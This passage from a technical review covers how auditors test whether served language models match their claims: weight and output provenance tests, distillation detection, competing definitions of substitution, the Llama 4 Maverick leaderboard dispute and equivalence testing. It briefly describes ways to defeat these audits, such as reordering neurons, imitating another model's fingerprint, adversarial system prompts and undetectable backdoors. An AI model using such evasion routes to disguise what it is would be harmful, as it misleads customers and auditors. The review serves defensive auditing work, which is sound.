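K contains the similarity of each pair of rows in X, and L does the same for Y. Multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding the products gives tr(KL). Rotating X doesn't change K, because (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, and any rescaling cancels in the fraction. The final score averages the results for the query and key matrices over all layers, using a version of CKA that corrects for small-sample bias.

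Zeng and colleagues tested 90 unrelated pairs of models and 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding images or sound, and conversion to a mixture of experts. The most heavily trained derivative was a coding model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens beyond its base model's training, nearly three times the total used to train Llama 2. The method separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, and each comparison took less than 30 seconds on one consumer GPU.

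Llama-2-7b-chat scored 99.93% against its base, while no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%. Of the two earlier methods compared, one gave some unrelated pairs more than 95%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the other missed half of the models with continued pretraining.

A test that makes no errors on ninety pairs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and the pairs reuse the same 20 models, so they aren't independent trials. The wide gap between the scores is more reassuring than the number of pairs.

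A similarity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a dispute over a model called Pangu, in which people argued for days about a similarity of 0.927 until someone showed how unrelated models scored. The *modelDNA* tool therefore reports each score alongside the scores of unrelated pairs. It also aims to distinguish copies, quantised copies, fine-tunes, heavier continued training and merges from the weights.

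### Independent starting points

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models started from independent random weights, and their test gives an exact p-value under certain assumptions about training. It uses the order of the neurons in each feed-forward stage, which is arbitrary when training begins. Ordinary training treats all the neurons alike, so if two models started independently, there is no particular reason for neuron 57 in one to resemble neuron 57 in the other. Fine-tuning leaves each neuron in its place, so neuron 57 in a fine-tuned model usually remains most similar to neuron 57 in its base.

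For each layer, the researchers match every neuron i in the first model with a neuron π(i) in the second, choosing the matching with the greatest total similarity. They then measure how well the matching preserves the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons. With four neurons, matching 1, 2, 3 and 4 to themselves gives r = 1. Matching them to 3, 1, 4 and 2 gives squared differences of 4, 1, 1 and 4, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so even a moderate correlation would be extremely unlikely by chance. The researchers convert r into a p-value for each layer and combine the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values.

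The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 examined. The table compares Llama-2-7b with eight other models, using this test and a measure of how much the models' next-token probabilities differ.

| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Difference in outputs (log scale, higher means more different) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
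| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.16 |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |

The original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, was closer to Llama 2 in its outputs than any of Llama 2's descendants were. Similar outputs are therefore weak evidence of shared weights, at least unless we have a good idea of how similar unrelated models usually are.

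Someone who reorders the neurons after fine-tuning can defeat this test, but Zhu and colleagues have a second version that resists this. In Llama's feed-forward stages, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one from each of two matrices, called the gate and up projections. Anyone who reorders one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way to preserve the output. The second test therefore matches the neurons once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

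This version's p-values are not proven to be exact, but over the 141 unrelated pairs they spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should. The test also linked Vicuna 1.5 to Llama 2 after the researchers retrained one of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward stages from scratch, whichever stage they chose. Because it can compare individual layers, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

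Neither version shows which model came first. Llemma's developers fine-tuned it from Code Llama, which came from Llama 2, and the tests would show that all three are related but not their order. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the order as a separate problem, to be solved after establishing that the models belong to one family. Its method adds a third model from the family and infers the order from how the differences between the models' weights overlap. The order matters in ownership disputes because, as Shang and colleagues point out, someone could claim credit for a model by presenting a close relative as its parent.

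### Testing descent through answers

Customers and rival developers often have only an endpoint to test. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, look for descent in answers alone. They send each model the same short, random prompts and keep only the first token of each answer. They choose prompts without an obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be". The similarity between a suspect g and a possible parent f is the share of n prompts on which they give the same token:

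μ = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

This share means little without a comparison, so the researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with unrelated *control models*. They conclude that the suspect descends from f only if it agrees with f significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 46%. With 500 prompts, the p-value is about 0.10, too high to conclude anything. With 3,000 prompts, it is about 0.001.

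The researchers tried the method on two collections of popular models from the sharing platform Hugging Face. One had 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 derivatives, and the other had 57 smaller pretrained models and 383 derivatives. *Precision* is the share of reported relationships that are real, and *recall* is the share of real relationships that the method finds.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
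|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Adding more prompts lowered precision slightly because the test began to detect faint but real similarities between unrelated models. More data can't fix this, because the null hypothesis is about resemblance, and two models may resemble each other for reasons other than descent.

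The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included specialised ones, and two coding models will agree more often than a coding model and a general one, regardless of their origins. The researchers also assume that nobody has altered a model's answers to hide its parent.

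### What an observer can learn without choosing prompts

An auditor may be unable to send special prompts. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, asked whether ordinary traffic is enough to recognise a derivative of a known model. Their method measures a gap in the likelihood of whole sequences and needs one log-probability per token. They tested 182 model variants from six families.

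The AUC for recognising descendants ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, even though the comparison models came from the same family and so were hard to rule out. An AUC near 1.00 is excellent, but at 0.85 a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would find only about 43% of descendants, assuming the statistic is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

The same measurements couldn't identify which derivative an endpoint was serving or reconstruct a family tree. An auditor might therefore learn that an endpoint probably runs a descendant of Llama, but not whether it is the one the provider named. An adversarial system prompt could also defeat the method, which didn't work at all without log-probabilities. An auditor without log-probabilities could still compare texts, but only if they knew the prompts. Kim and Lee recommend using passive evidence to decide which endpoints to investigate,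 not as proof against a provider.

Reconstructing a family tree requires more access. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the auditor can submit any prompt together with any answer and get the log-probability of every token in that answer. It also assumes that the auditor knows which tasks the developers might have trained for and has example data for each. These assumptions may suit a library of open models, but they are hard to meet for a commercial endpoint.

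### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

A test that compares weights should link DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to Llama but not to its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. It should link a student trained from random initialisation to no earlier model. In both cases, only the student's outputs can reveal the teacher.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, find that the student alone is usually not enough to identify the teacher. Their method also needs a *reference*, such as an earlier version of the student from before the distillation. The auditor collects answers from several possible teachers and measures the student's *loss* on each answer, which is the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The score for an answer is

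score = (reference's loss) − (student's loss)

Suppose a student has a loss of 0.8 on teacher A's answers and 0.6 on teacher B's. The lower loss on B may only mean that B's answers are easier to predict. If the reference's losses are 1.1 and 0.7, subtracting the student's losses gives scores of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so training has moved the student more towards A.

The researchers distilled four small models from three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. Choosing among four candidates, the method identified the right teacher for every student. Without the reference, the same likelihoods identified the right teacher for 29% of the students taught by a Llama model and for none of the others. In one experiment, training a student on 32 of a teacher's answers was enough for the method to identify that teacher.

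The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's own distilled models and of a seventh model from another developer. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers removed R1's written reasoning and used only its final answers. This is a serious limitation because auditors can't collect the reasoning that many closed models hide.

Establishing that a model had any of the suspected teachers is harder. The best candidate has to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the teacher. When the researchers set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, 83% of decisions were correct, but accuracy fell to 61% without any students of the teacher in question, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The stricter significance test also detected only one of seven students taught by Llama 3.3 70B, which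 doesn't write out long reasoning.

### Which traits a student inherits

A student may copy some of its teacher's habits and miss others. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) gave a teacher a hidden fingerprint that appears only in answers about school mathematics, and distilled students from 1,000 of its answers. The researchers varied how many of those answers were about mathematics, then tested each student with 100 questions on the subject.

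| Mathematics answers in the training data | Fingerprinted answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 78 |
| 800 | 93 |

The threshold for proof of ownership is 22 fingerprinted answers, so 50 training examples were enough for a student to reach it. None of the students showed the fingerprint on general questions. An auditor who tested a student only on subjects missing from its training data would therefore not find the teacher's fingerprint.

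Watermarks can pass to students too. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested students distilled from four watermarked teachers with 8 to 120 billion parameters. At a significance level of 5%, the test detected 96–100% of each teacher's students. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's tokens to make a student trained on them easier to detect. Both methods work only if the teacher's owner prepared the outputs before the student was trained on them.

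Traits can also spread through data that seems unrelated to them. In one example of *subliminal learning*, researchers tell a teacher to be obsessed with cats but have it write only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that earlier studies found the effect in several GPT models, a Qwen model and a Gemma model, though its title attributes the effect to LoRA. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own. Inspecting the training data may therefore not reveal everything a student has inherited, and a test for one exact trait could miss a related one.

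### Telling a student from its teacher

If a student model copied its teacher perfectly, no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Real students copy imperfectly, although there is little direct evidence from language models of the same size.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers, using 799 open-ended prompts, to tell which of two models had written a single answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

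| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its 4B student | 74.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8B student | 99.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its 2B student | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% |

All three students are smaller than their teachers, so size may explain part of the difference. The Mistral result probably reflects obvious surface differences, because a classifier that used only features such as length, layout and punctuation was right 99.3% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are separate releases, not a teacher and a student, but they show how well a classifier can distinguish models of equal size. If the classifier is equally accurate on both models, an auditor could keep both error rates near 5% by pooling about 22 answers. Modarres and colleagues also distinguished LoRA-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from one another.

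The best evidence on students the same size as their teachers comes from image classifiers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often disagreed with their teachers even in self-distillation, where both have the same architecture. Doubling a student's depth raised agreement by only 2–3%, so lack of capacity was not the main cause. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that agreement was always below 100%.

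For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' answers more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but closer imitation correlated only weakly with better performance. A student could therefore match its teacher's benchmark scores and still write noticeably different answers.

A little disagreement can be enough for an identity test. If a student gave a different top answer on 5% of prompts, an auditor would need about 59 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. Honest copies also disagree occasionally because of rounding, so the auditor would need more prompts than that.

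### Combining a weight test with an output test

Together, the two kinds of test can distinguish cases that neither can alone. Suppose a provider claims to serve Llama-3.1-8B but actually serves DeepSeek's distilled version. A weight test would show that the model comes from Llama, which might seem to support the provider. An output test would show that it doesn't behave like Llama-3.1-8B. Once the auditor has ruled out differences in settings and software, the two results point to a derivative. The auditor could then use Rawat and colleagues' method, with the original Llama as the reference, to identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

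If the weight test finds a relationship and the output test finds no difference, the model could be the claimed one, a quantised copy, or a derivative with changes too small or too rare for the output test to detect. Comparing the weights directly would show which of these it is, provided the provider uses those same weights to serve customers.

Results are hardest to interpret when two models have unrelated weights but similar outputs. The served model could be a freshly initialised student of the claimed one, but models trained on similar data can also resemble each other, as LLaMA and Llama 2 do. The auditor can rule out copied weights but needs further evidence, such as an inherited watermark or an earlier version of the suspected student, to show distillation.

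## Competing definitions of substitution, tried on the same cases

Weight tests and output tests can show what a provider is serving. The definition of substitution determines whether serving it under another model's name counts as one, and at least six definitions are plausible. To compare them, suppose a provider says it serves Llama-3.1-8B but doesn't specify precision, settings or prompts.

### Any change to the weights or the outputs

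Under the *weights definition*, a provider has substituted the model if even one weight it serves differs from the claimed weights. The most exact version of this definition is in Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules for deciding whether two models are related, which treats two models as identical only if one is a byte-equivalent copy of the other. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy of the public leaderboard Arena, comes close to this standard. It requires a developer whose model appears on Arena before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the model they will release.

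This definition leaves little room for argument, because anyone with both files can compare them. It also covers a hidden backdoor that no query could reveal. However, it counts harmless changes as substitutions, such as reordering neurons or rounding weights to 8 bits. A developer can solve much of this problem by publishing an approved hash for each acceptable version. More seriously, the definition misses changes to a model's behaviour that leave the weights untouched, such as a hidden instruction to advertise a product.

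Under the *output definition*, which Cai and colleagues use, a provider has substituted the model if any answer to any prompt is more or less likely than it would be from the claimed model, whatever the provider intended. Their list of possible substitutes includes smaller models, models from other families, quantised copies and fine-tuned variants. Zhu, Ye and colleagues likewise count any observable deviation, including one caused by a hidden prompt.

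The two groups differ over which prompts matter. Cai and colleagues consider prompts drawn from the customer's own use, while Zhu, Ye and colleagues consider every possible prompt. Suppose a provider claims to serve a base model but serves a derivative that differs from it only when writing Korean. A customer who writes only in English has received the claimed model by the first standard but not by the second.

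The best argument for the output definition is that customers pay for answers. A researcher who publishes results for Llama-3.1-8B needs answers from that model's distribution, and an undisclosed change can invalidate the results even if the provider meant no harm. But different GPUs and serving software also shift the probabilities slightly, so an auditor with enough data could flag almost any honest provider. Zhu, Ye and colleagues reduce the problem by using a reference copy in the expected configuration. *API-TAIL* goes further by accepting a set of configurations.

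### A different family, size or base model

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's identity as its family and parameter count. Under this *family-and-size definition*, a provider substitutes a model by changing its family, its size or both, for example by claiming a 3-billion-parameter Llama and serving a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. The paper treats numerical precision as a deployment choice within the same identity. A derivative with the same family and size fits none of these categories.

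Their test, SUMMARK, uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display. For each approved model, the auditor chooses a secret set of tokens and trains a small adapter that makes the summaries use those tokens more often. The auditor later counts the tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model. The test covers only the summary, so a provider that produces answers and summaries separately could still write the answer with another model. A provider that complies also runs a modified copy of its model to write each summary. The weights definition would forbid this unless the provider declared the adapter as part of the approved model.

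The family-and-size definition suits the frauds most likely to save money. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the IRIS audit, cite a study of unofficial resellers in which an endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B. About 45.8% of the endpoints in that study failed fingerprint verification. A definition meant to catch such cases can ignore small differences that would otherwise cause false alarms.

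Under this definition, a provider could remove a model's refusals and still be serving the "same" model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues could reply that they are studying substitution for profit, and that removing refusals saves no computation. That limit is reasonable for a study but poorly suited to a customer who chose the model partly for its safety training.

IRIS uses a *base-model definition*, in which the substitute is "a different, cheaper base model". Zhang and colleagues exclude changes in settings because these bring no extra profit, but that holds only when customers pay by the token. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee saves money by making a model reason less.

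The base-model definition leaves open whether serving a fine-tuned copy is a substitution. Read literally, it allows a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which still has the same base model. On that reading, the natural way to enforce the definition would be to test whether the served model descends from the base model. IRIS compares outputs instead, so it can flag endpoints that the definition would allow.

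Definitions of descent also differ on distillation. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues' weight test treats a student trained from random initialisation as independent of its teacher. Cisco counts distillation as indirect descent, so the same student would be related to its teacher under Cisco's rules. When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels two models independent, because a mistaken finding of descent could lead to a false accusation about licences or ownership.

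### A tolerance or a declaration

Under a *tolerance definition*, a provider has substituted the model only if the served version differs from the claimed one by more than a stated amount in quality or safety. If A is a score such as accuracy or refusal rate, and m is the margin, the served model is acceptable when

|A(served) − A(claimed)| < m

for every score on an agreed list. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to compressed copies that developers describe as "near-lossless". It allows providers to make models cheaper to run as long as customers don't lose anything they care about.

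However, the agreed scores may miss a change that matters, such as worse medical advice from a model that keeps its accuracy in mathematics. Under this definition, some providers that serve the right weights also count as substituting the model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 16.6 points lower on Ollama than on the reference software, far outside any reasonable margin. A defender could say that the customer has a valid complaint whether or not the weights are right, although "faulty service" would describe a problem with the right weights better than "substitution".

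Finally, under the *declaration definition*, a substitution is any departure from what the provider said it would serve. If D is the set of configurations that fit the provider's description, and s is the configuration it uses, s is a substitution when it is outside D. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of Arena's rules, applied this approach to third-party endpoints. It required their operators to disclose all the underlying models they used and to keep the endpoint unchanged while it was on the leaderboard.

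This definition lets a provider offer almost any derivative honestly. Together AI's switch from Mistral-7B to a larger Ministral model changed the weights, outputs and size, but a customer who had read the changelog could hardly call it secret. A customer who kept using the old name and never read the changelog might disagree, so the definition needs a rule about how visible a declaration has to be.

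A provider could also make a declaration too vague to violate, such as a promise to use "a suitable model". The best reply is to treat a specific model name as a declaration in itself. A provider that advertises Llama-3.1-8B makes a stronger promise than a provider that advertises automatic routing, and small print shouldn't be able to cancel that promise.

### Seven cases

The table shows whether each definition makes the following cases substitutions. In every case the provider has said only that it serves Llama-3.1-8B.

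| What the provider serves | Weights | Outputs | Family and size | Base model | Tolerance | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit copy | Yes | Yes | No | No | Usually no | Unclear |
| A copy with a merged LoRA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends on the training | Yes |
| A copy with refusals removed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, on safety | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably yes | Yes |
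| A newer release of the same size | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on its origin | Depends on the task | Yes |
| A same-size student trained from scratch | Yes | Yes, unless it is a perfect imitation | Unclear | Yes, unless distillation counts as descent | Depends on the student | Yes |
| The claimed weights with a new system prompt | No | Yes | No | No | Depends on the prompt | Unclear |

The six definitions give conflicting answers on every case. The family-and-size and base-model definitions allow both the merged LoRA and the copy without refusals, while the weights and output definitions forbid them. Only the tolerance definition can separate a harmless adapter from a dangerous edit, and only if the scores include safety.

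The "unclear" entries under family and size arise because the word "family" is ambiguous. DeepSeek's distilled model has Llama's weights but DeepSeek's name and much of its reasoning style. A student trained from scratch might have Llama's architecture and habits without any of its weights. A workable definition would have to specify whether family depends on the developer, the architecture or the origin of the weights.

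### Low-precision copies

The dispute over precision affects more providers than any other in the table. Cai and colleagues classify 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point copies as substitutes. *API-TAIL* treats endpoints that advertise 8-bit floating-point weights as ordinary honest providers, as it does those that state no precision. An auditor could therefore call the same 8-bit endpoint honest or dishonest depending on the paper they followed.

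Cai and colleagues rightly argue that a provider that conceals its use of an 8-bit copy can keep the savings. They also warn that quantisation may unintentionally affect safety or introduce biases. Customers can't weigh these risks if they don't know about them.

However, developers themselves call low-precision copies by the original model's name. Meta's announcement *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Llama 4 Scout as fitting on a single H100 GPU. This was true only with 4-bit weights, since Scout's 109 billion parameters take up about 109 gigabytes at 8 bits and an H100 typically has 80. A customer who runs the 4-bit version would still think they are running Scout.

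IRIS doesn't fit neatly into either position. An 8-bit copy has the same base model, so it falls outside the stated target, but it is cheaper to run, and Zhang and colleagues give lower running cost as their reason for choosing that target. Their audit also flags precision differences, and they present those flags as genuine findings.

Much of the disagreement disappears when providers state their precision. A provider that advertises 8-bit weights, as DeepInfra did for DeepSeek V4 Flash, misleads nobody by serving them, but one that advertises 16-bit weights and serves 8-bit ones has broken its promise. The case is harder when a provider doesn't state its precision, because customers may assume they are getting the precision the developer published, while providers may assume that 8-bit serving is normal. A marketplace could settle this by setting a default precision and requiring providers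 to disclose any departure from it.

### Derivatives, new releases and system prompts

For a derivative of the same size, the definitions differ mainly over motive. Those that focus on cheaper models assume that a provider substitutes to save money. But Cai and colleagues describe a busy provider that reroutes requests to a variant with different fine-tuning, which it could do without trying to save money. The customer gets different behaviour whatever the motive, and a company that removes refusals to attract users may profit without saving any computation.

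Swapping in a newer release raises a different question, because the replacement may be better. *API-TAIL* treats the older Qwen3.6-27B as a substitute when the provider claims Qwen3.8-27B, and most customers would agree. Many would welcome the opposite swap, but a researcher trying to repeat last year's experiment would not. The declaration definition handles this fairly well, because "Llama-3.1-8B" names a particular release, while customers can expect changes under a name that means "the latest version".

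The sources treat system prompts in three different ways. Zhu, Ye and colleagues count hidden prompts that weaken a model's safety training as deviations to detect. *API-TAIL* counts a default system prompt as a legitimate configuration, but treats endpoints that openly add their own prompts separately. Arena's April 2026 policy lets a developer choose a system prompt for a publicly released model. These rules suit different purposes, since a leaderboard can treat a known prompt as part of the product, while a customer who has written their own instructions may not want the provider to add others.

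### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The best-known dispute over a derivative with almost the same name as a released model took place on LMArena, the leaderboard now called Arena. Users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site calculates ratings from the votes. In March 2024 the organisation behind it, LMSYS (2024), published a policy limiting the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use.

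On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 4 Maverick. In the announcement, Meta highlighted a rating of 1417 on LMArena and, in the same sentence, attributed it to "an experimental chat version". The leaderboard listed that version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, while the downloadable model was Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

Meta's disclosure was therefore unclear. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry correctly. But Meta hadn't said that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

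Testers soon noticed that the downloadable model performed differently. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality to services that were still adjusting their software. He denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Software problems can lower a model's scores, but they could not explain the whole difference, because the leaderboard entry was a different version of the model.

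LMArena responded within days in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head results and promised to add the downloadable model. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers, and that it was updating the policy.

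In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the experimental version's released answers with the downloadable model's answers to the same prompts. They used another language model to judge which answer in each pair showed more of various traits. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no association. The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm and −0.75 for conciseness. A score of 0.97 means the judge found the experimental version's answer more verbose in at least 97% of pairs, so an auditor with a copy of the downloadable model could have noticed the difference after a handful of prompts.

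Style probably accounted for some of the high ranking. The experimental version was second on the leaderboard, but fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting. The downloadable model ranked 32nd on 12 April. AINews reports that it finished behind several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

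Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, later found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. They also pointed out that nothing guaranteed that a version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of their claims. It argued that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that choosing the best of many variants inflates a rating only slightly. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink as more votes came in. That estimate covers the effect of lucky results among variants and doesn't address a leaderboard entry that nobody could download.

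The experimental version was plainly a substitute for the downloadable one under the output definition. It was almost certainly one under the weights definition too, although outsiders couldn't compare the files. It was not a substitute under a literal base-model definition, or under the family-and-size definition, assuming the two versions were the same size. Under a tolerance definition, the answer would depend on how large a drop in ratings customers would accept.

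In this case, both sides could appeal to the declaration definition. Meta could point to the word "experimental" in the announcement and on the leaderboard. LMArena could reply that readers would naturally assume a rating in a model's announcement belongs to that model. Arena's current rule removes most of this ambiguity. If the released model differs from the version tested before release, Arena takes the entry off the leaderboard until it can evaluate the model again.

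### Showing that a difference is small enough

The tolerance definition requires a different statistical test. An identity test starts by assuming that the provider is honest, and it may fail to find a difference only because it has too little power. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* therefore commits in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence.

An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption. If Δ is the true difference in score, the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin:

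|Δ| ≥ m

The usual method is *TOST* (two one-sided tests). One tests whether Δ is above −m, and the other whether it is below +m. The provider passes only if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ to lie between −m and +m. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the result as a shift in the burden of proof.

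Suppose a customer accepts a difference of up to 3 percentage points, and the provider wants to serve an 8-bit copy. An auditor gives the same 1,000 questions to the original and the copy. The original answers 840 correctly and the copy 830. On 25 questions only the original is right, on 15 only the copy is right, and on the other 960 they are both right or both wrong.

The estimated difference is −1 point. Because both models answered the same questions, its standard error depends only on the 40 questions where they differed:

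√(25 + 15 − 10²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 points

The 90% interval is −1 ± 1.645 × 0.63, or about −2.0 to 0.0. It lies within 3 points of zero, so the copy passes. If the auditor had given each model a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.7 points and the interval −3.7 to 1.7. The copy would have failed, even with the same scores.

The number of questions also matters. The next table keeps the proportions the same and compares the equivalence test with an ordinary test for any difference.

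| Questions | Estimated difference | 90% interval | Does the ordinary test find a difference? | Does the copy pass the equivalence test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1 point | −3.3 to 1.3 | No | No |
| 1,000 | −1 point | −2.0 to 0.0 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −1 point | −1.3 to −0.7 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 questions, the auditor can't show either that the models differ or that they are close enough, but with 10,000 the auditor can show both. On the same evidence, the copy would then be a substitute under the output definition and acceptable under the tolerance definition.

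*NOLLI* (2026) found a real example of this pattern when it compared models' accuracy on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. It detected a difference between the languages for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point equivalence margin. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed.

The 5% error rate protects the customer in this kind of test. A copy that is really 3 points worse will pass at most about 5% of the time. The risk to an honest provider is that it may fail because the test is too small. If the two models are equally accurate and differ on a share d of the questions, the number needed for a 95% chance of passing is roughly

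n ≈ 13d / m²

When d is 4%, the provider needs about 580 questions for a margin of 3 points, but 5,200 for a margin of 1 point. Requiring agreement on many scores also makes it harder to pass. If an honest provider has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

Choosing the margin takes some judgement, and providers benefit from a wide one, so the customer should fix it before seeing any results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the groups of models to be separated were 30 to 48 points apart. It also repeated its tests with margins of 3 and 7.

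A margin that suits one task may be useless for another. With a margin of 5 points, Qwen3.6-27B could pass as Qwen3.8-27B on science questions but would fail badly on software engineering. A customer should choose tests that resemble their own work.

An average safety score can hide important changes. Suppose a derivative starts answering ten dangerous requests that the original refused, and starts refusing ten others. Its refusal rate hasn't changed, so it would pass a test of the average. The customer could instead limit the number of dangerous requests that the derivative answers but the original refused. A one-sided limit also makes sense for most safety scores, since few customers would object if a model became safer without becoming less useful.

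### Definitions that no test can enforce

A common objection to the strict definitions is that customers can't enforce them. An auditor who sees only text may miss a lightly trained adapter, and no efficient set of queries can find some deliberately hidden backdoors. The looser definitions are open to the same objection. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a provider might defeat a test meant to detect a different base model.

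But a promise can bind a provider even if customers can't check it from outside. Many ordinary contracts contain such promises, such as not to sell customers' data. Evidence of a breach may come from internal records, a former employee or the company's own statements. In the Maverick case, Meta's announcement and the name on the leaderboard showed that there were two versions, and the statistical comparison came later.

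However, a rule that is rarely enforced can put the providers that obey it at a disadvantage. If one company pays for 16-bit serving while its competitor secretly uses 8 bits, the competitor can charge less and may never face consequences. A strict contract should therefore specify what evidence the provider must keep or produce, such as logs, approved hashes of the weights or signed hardware reports.

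Defining substitution as only what auditors can currently detect would cause a different problem, because the definition would change whenever the tests improved. One step of fine-tuning would have become a substitution only when auditors moved from comparing sampled text to tracking token probabilities. Customers and providers can avoid this by agreeing separately on what the provider may serve and how much evidence an accusation requires. The contract can then forbid every undeclared derivative, while an auditor accuses a provider only after ruling out honest differences in serving.

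## How laws, licences and service terms treat modified models

A contract can forbid undeclared derivatives, but few existing rules do so by default. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that covers, from the customer's side, whether a service runs the model the customer contracted for. Lawmakers and developers do set rules for when a modified model counts as a different model, but mostly for other purposes, such as deciding who must document a model or what name it must carry. The same derivative can therefore count as a different model under one rule but not under another.

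### The European Union's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market under their own name, even if another company runs the servers that customers use. A provider's duties include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. When one company modifies another's model, it may be unclear which of them has to document the result.

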